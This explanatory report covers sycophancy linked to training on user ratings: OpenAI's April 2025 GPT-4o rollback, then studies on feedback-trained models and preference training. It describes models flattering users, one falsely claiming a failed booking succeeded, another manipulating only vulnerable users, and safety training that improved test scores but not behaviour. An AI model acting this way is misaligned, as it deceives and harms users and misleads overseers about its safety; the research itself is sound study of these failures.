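OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known failure linked to thumbs ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
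| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about a day |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |

OpenAI said that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

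OpenAI is much more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more broadly to too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

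Several changes could plausibly cause a problem together even if each is harmless alone, and testing them separately would not reveal it. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one on the primary reward. Two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.5 points higher, and each has a weight of 0.4. Adding either signal alone reduces the honest reply's lead by 0.2 points, to 0.1. Adding both reduces it by 0.4, which puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.1.

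OpenAI tested the combined update before release, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. The ordinary evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and product usage. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up should score well on thumbs ratings, so the A/B test probably missed the same problems as the training.

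Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

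### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers had already shown in simulations that training on users' ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on good and bad ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In each round, the users talked to the latest version and the researchers updated it with KTO.

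The model had already been through safety training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error usually brought a bad rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rewarded the model for agreeing, and it learned to encourage them.

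The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting vulnerable. Their profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users gave sensible ratings. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users and encouraged their harmful plans, but behaved normally with everyone else. A policy can respond differently to different users, so sensible ratings from the other 98% do not remove the reward for manipulating the 2%.

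Adding safety examples throughout training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

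These results show what a model can learn if some users reward harmful replies. The researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable, so the results aren't evidence of how common such users are. The researchers also call one of their settings unrealistic.

### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

Preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies the reward favours. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it with probability p. After training, the probability is

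p × M₁ / [p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀]

where M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over replies that agree and M₀ is the average over replies that correct the user. Sycophancy rises if M₁ is larger than M₀ and falls if it is smaller. For example, suppose the model agrees 10% of the time and β is 0.25. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 more than every correction, the model will agree 45% of the time after training. If the corrections score 0.5 more, it will agree 1.5% of the time.

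The researchers tested which case is more common by having publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each of many prompts containing a mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

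Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions. Someone who believes a myth may prefer a reply that repeats it, while an independent rater is less likely to share the belief. The researchers have not tested this, but it applies to thumbs ratings, where users judge replies to their own messages.

Preference data gives the idea only limited support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid raters who imagined themselves as the user, and by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. It led by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The last two datasets differed much more on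 false or unjustified moral claims, where the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but the less agreeable reply led by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. However, these two datasets also differ in their instructions and the kinds of questions they contain, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

Sycophancy also appears before any preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Training OLMo 3 on verifiable rewards produced one of the largest later increases, 11.7 points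 on a test of agreement with users' opinions.

Human preferences may still be partly responsible for the sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial chatbots that had already been through preference training, so the models could have picked up sycophancy by imitating them.

Researchers disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for two behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of various models multiple-choice questions. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted towards B, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. Pretraining was therefore enough to produce this behaviour.

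By contrast, the base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", especially answers they held firmly. Models with further training gave up correct answers more often, starting with supervised fine-tuning. This behaviour then became less common with preference training in the Tülu 3 models, but even more common in OLMo 2.

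The data used for preference training helps explain such differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of correct answers OLMo 3 abandoned under pressure rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. Most of the increase came from pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred reply and a very small one wrote the rejected reply. The developers assumed that the larger model's replies were better, so no person chose between them. But the larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when a user objected.

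Blank and colleagues tested the effect by swapping the labels on these pairs. The trained model gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time when the small model's replies were marked as preferred. KTO and five other methods that learn from both good and bad examples increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Imitating only the preferred replies had less than half the effect.

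The individual examples looked harmless. Only 11 of about 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible had little effect. The model seems to have learned from small differences across the whole dataset, so a company can't rely on finding and deleting a few sycophantic replies.

The best-supported conclusion is that preference training can cause sycophancy but often isn't the main cause. None of these experiments trained a model on real thumbs ratings, so they don't show how much the new signal contributed to the GPT-4o failure.

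### How companies use thumbs ratings

Companies use thumbs ratings to train models, choose training examples, compare versions and find faults. They publish few details, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings affect any current product. In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI said it used thumbs ratings to help teach its models to apply its written principles. Neither of its two statements includes a plan to stop using the ratings.

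Users' ratings are worth keeping because annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share users' goals or know what users need. Ratings are also easy to collect in large numbers, and a reward model can learn from them even though each concerns a single reply. Han and colleagues tested this by splitting existing preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. The reward model trained on these examples was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs.

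Live use also reveals faults that the rest of the process misses. Meta's character model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and its reward model was biased towards English replies. To correct this, Nie and colleagues collected failures from real conversations and more preference data. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. OpenAI likewise considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. User feedback was among the signals the company was monitoring when it decided that the GPT-4o update had failed.

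Han and colleagues recommend checking P[Love] before each release, alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and holding back any model whose predicted rate of heart reactions falls. Developers can then use the prediction to spot a version that users will like less, without training the chatbot to say goodbye.

Users' reactions are a less informative check on a chatbot once it has trained on them, as OpenAI's A/B test illustrates. Whether users come back weeks later would be a more independent measure, but it is harder to use. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals like this are difficult to predict from individual replies.
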